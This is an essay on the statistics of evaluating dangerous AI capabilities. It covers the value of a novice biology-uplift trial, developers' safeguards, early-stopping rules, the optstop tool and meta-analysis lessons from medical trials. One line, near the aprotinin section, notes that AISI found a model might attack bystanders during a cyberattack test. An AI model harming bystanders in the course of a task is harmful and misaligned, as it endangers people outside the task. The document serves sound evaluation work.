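A safeguard that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth $300 million if the chance of an outbreak is 0.3%, and $200 million if it is 0.2%. On either estimate, it is worth having if it costs $50 million and not if it costs $1 billion. The new, lower estimate changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $200 million and $300 million, because it is then no longer worth its price. Dropping it would save $50 million on average, assuming that the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A 4% chance that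 somebody faced such a decision would have been enough to pay for the trial.

That calculation uses hindsight. Before the trial, its organisers would also have had to count the results that might have raised the estimate, which could have been worth far more. At a 0.7% chance of an outbreak, the same safeguard is worth $700 million, so rejecting it as too expensive at $400 million would have been a costly mistake.

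For a developer with a low action threshold, though, the trial probably had no value. Suppose the developer thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to help novices as much as the median respondent expected or not to help them. After the trial, the probability that it helps that much falls to about 18%. This is still above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, so the developer keeps its filters, as it would have after a strongly positive result.

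The evidence for relaxing a filter is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because the trial tested the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, since models improve, people get better at using them, and others build tools on top of them. The trial was most likely to teach something useful to a developer that had no filters and had assumed the danger was remote, because a large positive result might have changed its mind.

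### Whether anyone acted on the result

No developer or government appears to have announced a change to its safeguards because of the trial. Anthropic is the easiest to check, because its models were in the trial and it publishes much of its reasoning. It had applied stricter safeguards to its most capable models since 2025 as a precaution, and it kept them in its risk report of February 2026, the month the trial came out. The report's table of evidence on biological and chemical weapons doesn't mention the trial, but there may not have been time to add it.

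The risk report does mention the question that the trial addressed. Anthropic was still very unsure how much its models would help someone through months of real work, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. It kept the safeguards on despite that uncertainty, so evidence that reduced the uncertainty a little gave it no obvious reason to change anything.

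Anthropic did tighten its safeguards, but for a different reason. It had been confident that its 2025 models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research. By September 2026 it could no longer give that assurance about its newest models, and it restricted a wide range of biology questions on them, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the evidence from controlled tests ambiguous and explains that the company introduced strong safeguards anyway.

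Anthropic still runs trials of this kind, in which people draft plans with and without its models, but only for models less capable than its best. It has not yet decided which level of safeguards to apply to those models, so a result can change what it does. It gives its best models the stricter safeguards without a new trial. This is the rule one would expect from the value of information, even though it means running the expensive test on the less dangerous models.

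Righetti argues that the trial helped decision-makers because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results should bring them into use. Developers could have done that here, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. If the Forum's members had written down beforehand what they would do at 5%, 25% and 50%, outsiders could now tell whether the trial had failed to change a decision or had confirmed one.

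### Whether to test novices again

Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and Righetti would like to see trials of this kind at regular intervals. The first trial made the next one more useful by measuring how many novices succeed without AI, a figure experts had disagreed about widely. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are there. A large effect would also be much easier to detect than a small one. Raising the success rate by 15 percentage points from the 6.6% baseline would nearly quadruple the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling.

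However, the baseline may become outdated. Signature Science, a contractor that took part in a RAND study, reports that 16 practitioners who run similar trials described trouble with changing models, shifting baselines and changes in users' skill with AI. If a second trial found a higher success rate, it would need its own comparison group to show how much of the increase came from the models.

A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Interest in novices comes from a threat model in which one person or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* analyses that case and warns that others, such as misuse by states, need separate analysis. Critics of this focus argue that trained people will get dangerous help from AI sooner, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the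 time a trial shows that novices can succeed, people with some training may have had that help for years. Two past cases give the critics some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. A country of 300 million people would then have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so biologists with doctorates would include, on average, only 0.2. For the two groups to add equally to the danger, AI would have to raise a biologist's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's. This conclusion depends heavily on the figures, which are invented. It also matters how much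 AI helps novices, because if it barely raises their chance of success, the gain for biologists could easily be 1,500 times as large. The trial gives some reason to think that the gain for novices was small in mid-2025.

How small is still in dispute. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry to build a bomb. The trial has evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, though a determined attacker would have more than the trial's eight weeks.

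Anthropic's evidence from actual use points towards experts. All five biology cases it described in September 2026 involved research work, several with links to state or military institutions, and none involved a beginner. Its filters had let most of the work on toxins through because it had designed them to keep known weapons from novices. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of user is, and it does not regard them as evidence of an imminent attack. They do show that a filter can work as intended against novices and still leave the question about experts open.

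Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with beginners. Righetti expects recruitment to be more difficult, and success to be harder to define when the task is original research instead of an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so a random split can easily produce unequal groups. To address this, an evaluator can have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, and vary which comes first. The evaluator then compares each expert's two results with each other, which requires fewer experts than comparing separate groups.

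Such a trial would matter because there is little evidence on experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. That judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*. Results from a few more experts could overturn it, which would give Anthropic a reason to treat the model differently. A developer that already has filters against novices would probably do better to use the four people and $1.9 million for a trial with experts than for a second trial with beginners.

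## Rules for stopping a study while it is running

An evaluator can save part of a study's cost by ending it early. But if she watches the results come in and stops as soon as they look convincing, she will often stop because of a chance result. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for more than half a century, because people can die if a trial runs too long or stops too soon. Many of their methods also suit tests of AI models.

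### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose an evaluator compares the hacking skill of a new model with that of its predecessor, and the two are equally good. She plans 500 runs of each and checks the results after every 100. At each check she calculates a z-score, which is the difference between the models divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). When there is no real difference, the z-score has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below -1.96, so results outside that range are usually called significant.

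The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single look at the data. If there is no real difference, the probability that at least one of five evenly spaced looks is statistically significant is 14.2%, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington. The probability is 8.3% with two looks, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. The probability for five looks is lower than the 22.6% for five independent tests because successive looks at one study share most of their data and so tend to agree.

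### Raising the bar

In a group sequential design, researchers set a higher threshold at each look at the data than a single test would need, so that the total chance of crossing any threshold by luck is 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time, which for five looks is a z-score of 2.413. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts high and falls. For five looks, it starts at 4.562, and each later value is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number.

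| Look | Share of data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.960 | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.960 | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.960 | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.960 | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.960 | 2.413 | 2.040 |
| False positive rate | | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, researchers keep a running total of one group's lead over the other and stop early only if it is already as large as it would need to be at the end. After a fifth of the data, chance would produce a lead that large about five times in a million.

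Pocock's bar makes it easier to stop early, but a study that runs to the end then has to clear 2.413 instead of about 2, so it needs more participants. In one of the University of Washington's examples, a trial needs 165 people per group if nobody looks before the end. With four looks, it needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming bars and 195 with Pocock's. Pocock himself recommends against his procedure. The older Haybittle-Peto rule sets the bar at 3 for every early look and 1.96 for the last. It is easy to remember, but it can give odd results. A z-score of 2.5 at the fourth look would miss the early bar, but if the lead then shrank and the score fell to 2.1 at the last look, the result would count.

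Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming both assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, and real studies are seldom so tidy. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 by treating the permitted error as a budget. The researchers decide in advance how much of it they may have spent by each stage of the study. For a 2.5% chance of falsely claiming a benefit, the most popular schedule is:

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

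Here t is the share of the data collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the University of Washington's example, a trial will end after 200 deaths. If the first look comes at 58 deaths, t is 0.29 and the researchers can spend only 0.003%, which puts the bar at 4.00. By 110 deaths they can have spent a total of 0.25%, and the bar is 2.81. By the end they can have spent the full 2.5%, and the bar is 1.97. They can add or move a look, as long as the results so far don't prompt the change.

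An evaluator comparing two models, or two groups of people, can use these thresholds unchanged. How much stopping early saves depends on when the results arrive. In Active Site's biology trial, all the participants worked during the same eight weeks, so the organisers would already have paid for most of the work by the time an early look could have given a clear answer. Stopping early can save more in a trial that recruits people in waves.

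### Stopping because the study can't succeed

Researchers can also stop a study for futility, when it has little chance of finding the effect it was designed to detect. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the finished study would reach significance, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data.

The estimated chance of success depends heavily on the effect assumed for the rest of the trial. Suppose a trial began with a 90% chance of detecting the effect its organisers expected. Halfway through, its z-score is only 0.5, when about 2.3 was expected. If the expected effect holds in the second half, the trial still has a 51% chance of success. If the second half continues like the first, the chance is 4%. In *Conditional Power*, Anderson and Zhao (2025) note that the calculation is only as useful as the estimate of the treatment effect for the remainder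 of the trial.

Futility rules seem to do better late in a trial than early. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* applied several limits on conditional power to finished trials. At the halfway point, even a limit of 40% would have stopped none of 29 trials, although 20 of them went on to fail. With 70% of the patients in, a limit of 30% would have stopped 11 of 24 trials, and all 11 failed. Committees often don't use a formal limit. In *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, only three of 52 trials stopped for futility gave conditional power as a reason.

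For an automated test, the calculation can be simple. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard only if a model succeeds in at least 20 of 100 runs, and it has succeeded in five of the first 90. The last ten runs can't change the decision, so the evaluator should cancel them.

### Who decides

The people running a trial usually hope it will work, so in medicine a separate data monitoring committee watches the results. It has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, a statistician or two and an ethicist. The committee typically meets once or twice a year and keeps the investigators from seeing how each group is doing. It can only make recommendations, but the sponsor almost always accepts them. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, say members should have no investment in the sponsor and earn no more than ordinary consultants'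 fees. They also regard the statistical thresholds for stopping as guidelines, because a committee must also consider the quality of the data and the evidence from other trials.

Few AI evaluators need a committee to watch an automated test. An evaluator might want one for a long trial with human participants, or for any test whose result could delay a product, because the developer then has a reason to prefer one stopping point to another.

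### Harm and benefit: the CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who have had a heart attack. Patients with these irregular heartbeats die more often, so doctors widely believed that the drugs saved lives, and some felt it was unethical to give anyone a placebo. The investigators planned to test only for benefit. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring committee added a threshold for harm, as far from zero as the one for benefit. The committee made this threshold advisory so that it would not be binding.

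In September 1988, the committee saw the first results, with the groups labelled only by code. Nineteen people in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, and three in the other. The gap crossed the threshold for harm, but these events were about 5% of the number the trial expected, and the committee decided it was too soon to act. Hospitals had also been slow to report. With the late reports added, the count for that date was 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the threshold. Early results can mislead an evaluator of AI agents in the same way, because they will overstate the failure rate if failed runs finish sooner than successful ones.

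By April 1989, the results had crossed the threshold for stopping, with only about 15% of the expected events recorded. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's preliminary report, *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989). The committee recommended dropping both drugs.

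In 1989, the committee's formal rule required as much proof of harm as of benefit. When the trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, the committee changed the rule to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm about harm and a 2.5% chance of a false claim of benefit. The continued trial also gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks of treatment, when the original trial had given everyone a drug. The committee ended the trial in July 1991 because 15 people on moricizine had died suddenly in those two weeks, compared with three on placebo. The long-term comparison had not shown harm, but its conditional power for showing a benefit had fallen below 10%. The committee didn't need proof of long-term harm, because doctors have no reason to prescribe a drug that is dangerous at first and unlikely to help later.

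DeMets, Pocock and Julian think it is generally right to require less proof of harm than of benefit when comparing a new treatment with an established one. They cite MERIT-HF, a trial of a heart-failure drug, whose committee could stop early for benefit only at a z-score of 3.5 but could stop for harm at 2.6, falling to 2.3 by the end. The US Food and Drug Administration also considers the threshold for harm to be usually lower, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. However, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes nine trials that found harm, most of which had used the same threshold for harm and benefit.

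Even a lower threshold for stopping must be high enough that a study doesn't end because of bad early results that may not last. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy, the treated women had 1.8 times the risk of heart disease after one year, but after four years the two groups were about equal. In ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, early deaths were higher in the treated group by two standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and the drug reduced deaths by 15% among 16,000 patients.

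In AI testing, declaring a model safe enough to release without a safeguard is the counterpart of claiming a benefit. An evaluator can reasonably stop testing and report a danger on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the model safe. How much weaker depends on the developer's threshold for acting.

### Do studies that stop early exaggerate?

Stopping thresholds control how often researchers claim an effect that isn't there, but they don't ensure that estimates of an effect's size are correct. For example, many evaluators might test a model that succeeds 20% of the time. Each does ten runs, stops if four or more succeed, and otherwise does ten more, then reports the overall success rate. About one in eight evaluators will stop early, and their reported rates will average 43%, more than double the true rate. The rest will report an average of 18%.

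*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. The relative risk in the first group was on average 0.71 times the relative risk in the second. For example, if the trials that had not stopped early found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the ones that had would typically have found a cut of 43%. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events. After adjusting for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no difference. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

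In the letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor called the comparison a logical error, because a trial's results determine whether it stops early, so sorting trials this way guarantees a gap between the groups. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that leaving out the trials that stopped early would itself bias the average. In the invented example, the average across all evaluators is 21%, close to the true 20%, but leaving out those who stopped early lowers it to 18%. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early stopping tends to produce high estimates, but pointed out that statistical corrections exist and that continuing to give people an inferior treatment to get a more precise estimate raises serious ethical concerns.

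Bassler's team replied that few trials apply the corrections, and that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the trials that stopped early with all trials, including the early stoppers. Both sides can be right. The method is nearly unbiased over many studies, but someone looking at a single study that stopped early on a striking result should expect the true effect to be smaller than reported.

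For an AI evaluator, the bias from stopping early matters most when a decision depends on the size of the risk. An inflated estimate may do little damage if the developer only needs to know whether a model can do something. If the developer is deciding between a basic and a full safeguard, the inflation could lead it to choose the wrong one. An evaluator who stops because a model is performing poorly will tend to make the opposite error and report too low a rate.

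### optstop: stopping when the estimate is precise

An automated test of an AI model usually consists of many items (questions or tasks). The model attempts each item several times because its answers vary. Evaluators normally set the same number of attempts for every item in advance, even if the model gets one item right every time and another only sometimes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a free tool from AISI that stops running attempts once an estimate is precise enough.

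optstop measures precision with a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, 97% by default. The evaluator chooses how narrow the interval has to be. A width of 0.05, for instance, means the estimate is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way. optstop stops repeating an item when the interval for that item is narrow enough. When the interval for a whole grouping, such as one model on one task, is narrow enough, it skips the rest of that part of the test. For groupings, it uses a hierarchical model, which combines the results for items with few attempts with data from the other items, so that an odd result on one item has less effect on the estimate.

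A second rule covers estimates that are slow to become precise. optstop fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops the test if the line is nearly flat and the widths are not starting to shrink faster. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its full budget.

After a string of failures the interval is narrow, but the model may still succeed on a rare later attempt, and in a test for a dangerous ability that success may be what the evaluator is looking for. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which in effect reduces a target of five points to one point. This also makes the second rule five times stricter.

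Pilditch argues that an evaluator can check a Bayesian estimate as often as she likes, because it depends only on the data and her starting beliefs, not on her reason for stopping. DeMets, Pocock and Julian hold that repeated looks cause problems under both Bayesian and frequentist statistics. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a Bayesian probability is right on average if the starting beliefs are realistic, but if they aren't, an evaluator who stops at the first convincing result will be wrong more often than she thinks. Stopping once the estimate is precise enough is less risky, since she isn't waiting for a particular answer. With pass-or-fail scores, though, this rule isn't entirely neutral, because intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a study stops sooner if its early results fall there.

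Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks on a scale, and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials (200 items with ten attempts each). He ran all of them and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped 81% of the trials on average, with a range of 57% to 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Optstop would have skipped the most trials, about 95%, with continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

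These large savings come from tests with many items and attempts, and a test with fewer of either has less to cut. The tests were public ones in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not long hacking tasks. For items marked on a scale, the savings also depended on the order of the items. They ranged from 57% to 92% in the original order and were at least 95% when Pilditch shuffled the items. The tool is valid only if the order is random, but AISI's testing software doesn't shuffle items unless the evaluator turns shuffling on.

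The study also compared the shorter test only with the full run of the same test. This shows that the two give the same answer, but a flawed test would pass that comparison too. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore treat "within 2.5 points" as a little optimistic.

The nine settings did not test the safeguard for rare successes, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data in which 0.65% of attempts succeeded. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true value. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, the safeguard in this experiment applied to any rate below 10%, whereas the default limit is 1%. If the tool compares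 its reported estimate with the limit, an estimate of 2.7% after 120 trials would not trigger the default safeguard. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous behaviour should probably raise the limit.

The second stopping rule has even less evidence behind it. Pilditch checked that it works, but with settings a hundred times looser than the defaults. At the default settings, it would not have stopped any of the nine tests.

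AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests adopting the tool cautiously, first applying it to finished tests, then running it alongside live tests without letting it stop them, and only then letting it stop tests. The evaluator could use the runs she saves for longer attempts at hard tasks, where a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is.

### Stopping when the decision is clear

An evaluator may have enough evidence for a decision long before she has a precise estimate, or long after. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if a model succeeds at a task more than 20% of the time, and it has succeeded in 30 of 50 independent runs. The best estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. This estimate is imprecise, but if the true rate were 20%, the chance of 30 or more successes would be less than one in a billion, so the developer should add the safeguard.

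To estimate the rate to within 2.5 points either way, the evaluator would need about 1,475 runs at 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.025²), or about 1,800 at optstop's default of 97%. The extra 1,400 or more runs would make the reported rate more precise but would almost certainly not change the decision. This is the same reasoning as for the expected value of sample information, applied to each further batch of runs.

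A precision target can also stop a study before it settles the developer's decision. With a target of five points, optstop would stop at an interval from 18% to 22%, even though the model's success rate could still be on either side of a 20% threshold. The evaluator could continue, but it may not be worth it if the harm rises steadily with the success rate, because a wrong choice at 21% would then make little difference.

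Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s for stopping a test once the choice between two conclusions is clear. The evaluator picks two success rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not, say 10% and 30%. She keeps a running product that starts at 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new result. A success multiplies it by 3, because success is three times as likely at 30% as at 10%. A failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, she stops when the product goes above 19 or below 1/19. Three successes in a row are enough to call the model dangerous, and 12 failures in a row are enough to clear it. If she wants only a 1% chance of clearing a dangerous model, she needs 19 straight failures, but three straight successes are still enough to call it dangerous. The later CAST rules have the same asymmetry, but Wald's method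 puts it in a form that suits an automated test.

Pilditch chose precision because evaluators often want to describe what a model can do rather than decide between two hypotheses. That makes sense for AISI, whose results go to governments and companies with different thresholds. A developer considering a single safeguard can stop much sooner. With several known thresholds, the evaluator can continue until the interval excludes all of them. If the developer in the example would also switch to a stronger safeguard at 65%, then 30 successes in 50 runs are enough to decide on the first safeguard but not the stronger one.

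All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Fifty attempts at one task can show how well the model does that task, but they are weak evidence about similar tasks. An evaluator who wants to know about hacking in general would learn more from one attempt at each of 50 tasks.

### When nothing has succeeded yet

If a model has failed every time, its estimated success rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher. An evaluator can bound the true rate by finding the highest one that could plausibly have produced so many failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 failures, the rate could still be about 6%. After 300, the upper bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

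Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So 300 clean runs may be plenty if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, but they provide little reassurance if an attempt costs a few pence and nobody notices the failures.

One success in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the success rate only from 1% to about 1.6%, but the evaluator now knows that the model can do the task. If that was all she wanted to know, she can stop there. She should not report one divided by the number of runs as the success rate, because she chose to stop on a success. If the true rate is 1%, evaluators who stop at the first success will report an average of 4.7%. To estimate the rate, she has to fix a number of further runs in advance and count only those.

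## Why medicine kept testing questions that were already answered

A monitoring committee can stop a single trial, but nobody has the authority to stop a series of trials that separate teams run in different countries. Each team decides for itself whether the question is still open, often without looking closely at what the others found. As a result, medical researchers have kept testing a treatment for years after the answer was clear, and have overlooked a serious danger in data they already had.

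### Adding up the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers repeat the calculation after each new trial, which shows when the combined result became convincing.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 heart-attack patients and compares them with 100 others. Fifteen treated patients die, compared with 20 untreated ones. The odds of dying are 15 to 85 with the drug and 20 to 80 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.71, where anything below 1 favours the drug. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.47. This includes 1, so the trial can't establish whether the drug helps. If seven more teams get the same result, all eight will report no significant effect. But the interval for their pooled results is 0.54 to 0.92, which excludes 1. A doctor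 who read the eight reports one at a time could easily conclude that the drug doesn't work.

The history of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is similar. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled 33 trials from 1959 to 1988 that gave the drug intravenously after a heart attack. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92. Another 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Most of those patients were in two trials, GISSI (11,712) and ISIS-2 (17,187).

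Streptokinase became a textbook example of wasted research, but *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) disputes that the giant trials were wasteful. Recalculating the pooled result after every trial raises the chance of a false positive, just as repeated looks at the data do within one trial. The paper estimates that a conclusive answer needed about 8,600 patients, and researchers in 1973 had data from 28% of that number. The pooled result in 1973 had a z-score of about 2.7, while a single trial at that stage would typically need about 4 to stop early. By the paper's calculation, the evidence became conclusive in 1985, after both giant trials had begun.

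They also think nobody should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with heparin, others with a placebo, glucose or no treatment, and they counted deaths at anything from three weeks to six months. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) uses the case of intravenous magnesium to argue that pooling small, flawed trials can produce a result that looks certain but is wrong. Pooled small trials had suggested that magnesium cut heart-attack deaths by about half, and then a trial of 58,000 people found no benefit.

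The giant streptokinase trials also changed what doctors did. Egger and Davey Smith note that clot-dissolving drugs became widely recommended only after these trials. The ISIS-2 investigators' own 1985 review had concluded that the benefit was real and that no plausible bias could explain it, but they ran the trial anyway because many doctors did not yet trust meta-analysis. ISIS-2 also tested aspirin, which reduced the odds of death almost as much as streptokinase did, so part of the trial addressed a different question. The other 23 later trials are harder to defend, because they averaged about 245 patients and few could have persuaded a sceptic.

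An evaluator can use the same arithmetic on trials of AI. Active Site's biology trial estimated that AI multiplied novices' success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval that included 1, meaning no effect. Four trials of that size with the same result would have a pooled interval of about 1.02 to 1.9, which excludes 1, although each trial's own interval would include it. The evaluator should therefore pool existing trials before deciding that she needs another, provided they tested similar people, tasks and models.

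### Aprotinin: one outcome settled, another open

Surgeons used aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues pooled 64 trials and found that it clearly reduced the need for blood transfusions. The estimate had been stable since the 12th trial, in June 1992. Most of the teams that ran the other 52 trials seem not to have checked the earlier results. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, the share of earlier trials that each new report cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Only seven of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the median size, and none cited either of two systematic reviews.

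Fergusson was also one of the leaders of BART, a publicly funded Canadian trial that compared aprotinin with two older drugs, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid. Aprotinin cost $1,200 to $1,500 per patient and the others about $150, according to CTV News' *Anti-bleeding drug linked to higher death rate*. In October 2007, the investigators stopped the trial early on the advice of its monitoring board. Of the high-risk patients on aprotinin, 6.0% had died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% on the other drugs. Massive bleeding still seemed less common with aprotinin (9.5% against 12.1%). Bayer, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug, and the full results came out in 2008.

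The earlier trials were poorly suited to showing whether aprotinin caused more deaths than the other two drugs. A trial needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% death rate from a 4% one. The median aprotinin trial had about 32 in each group, so the expected number of deaths per group was one or two at either rate. Many trials also compared aprotinin with a placebo. Pooled, those trials suggested that it might reduce deaths, but a surgeon choosing between the three drugs needs to know how they compare with one another, and a 2005 review found too little evidence to say.

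Researchers should thus have stopped testing whether aprotinin reduced bleeding, while continuing to study the drug. An evaluator who closes a question should write down which outcome and comparison she considers settled. For example, evaluators may not need to keep testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, even though nobody has yet checked whether it will attack bystanders during a test, as AISI discovered.

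The finding about deaths was also later disputed. In 2012, the European Medicines Agency called BART's results unreliable, criticising uneven use of the blood thinner heparin and the exclusion of some patients from the analysis. It also said that other studies had not replicated the result. It recommended allowing aprotinin again for a narrower group, heart-bypass patients at high risk of major blood loss, on condition that a registry tracked its use. Health Canada had reached a similar view in 2011. BART's investigators rejected the criticisms, reporting that the risk of death was still more than 40% higher with aprotinin when they included nearly all the excluded patients. They argued that regulators should have required a second large trial.

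Europe got a registry instead. Aprotinin returned to the market there in 2016, and the registry's first safety report, in 2022, raised no safety concerns, according to *Half-Dose versus Full Dose of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery* (Colson, Gaudriot and colleagues, 2025). But everyone in the registry took aprotinin, so it can't show whether another drug would have been safer. Colson and colleagues used it to compare doses. About 3.2% of patients on the full dose needed a second operation for bleeding, compared with 4.4% on the half dose, but kidney injury was more common on the full dose. Colson and colleagues still want a large randomised trial comparing both doses with tranexamic acid.

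### Infant sleep: the evidence nobody had pooled

For decades, many childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's best-selling guide recommended back sleeping in 1955 and front sleeping in 1956. His 1958 edition argued that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit, but nobody had tested this. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found books recommending front sleeping from 1943 to 1988.

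An early warning came from a 1944 study in which 68% of the infants who died suddenly had been lying on their fronts, according to Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). New York's health department briefly campaigned against the position. A paediatrician covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet, so he or she rejected the idea that infants who died suddenly were suffocating.

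By 1970, two studies had compared the sleeping positions of infants who died with those of healthy infants. Gilbert and colleagues later pooled them using Lau's method and found that the odds of sudden death were 2.93 times as high for infants who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back, with an interval from 1.15 to 7.47. Nobody pooled them at the time. One of the original researchers doubted his own result because it was significant for the infants' usual position but not for the position in which they were found dead. No further study appeared until 1986, although several teams had collected data by then. The first overview came out in 1988.

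Campaigns in the early 1990s told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and sudden infant deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues crudely estimate that the old advice led to 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia.

The evidence in 1970 was much weaker than this makes it sound. The confidence interval was wide, and the comparison between front sleeping and all other positions combined did not become statistically significant until 1986. But turning a baby over takes almost no effort, so little evidence was needed to act, and two studies were probably enough to justify changing the advice while research continued. Gilbert and colleagues add that even readers unconvinced by the pooled result would have had reason to publish the unpublished data sooner.

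More studies of the same kind would also have had the same bias. Families who follow health advice tend to have lower risks for other reasons, so the front position looked safer than it was while official advice recommended it. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. Part of that difference may come from how parents remembered or reported the position.

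In this case, the best next step in 1970 was to spend a few days reading the existing papers and to write to colleagues who had unpublished data. An evaluator who suspects a new danger can start the same way, by collecting old test logs and other teams' results. She may learn from them which new test would be worth running.

### Why the studies continue

Testing Treatments blames unnecessary research on funders, universities, ethics committees and journals as well as researchers. Any of these institutions could ask for a review of earlier trials before approving or publishing a new one. A team that already knows how to run a test is also tempted to repeat it, because a new design takes more work and may fail.

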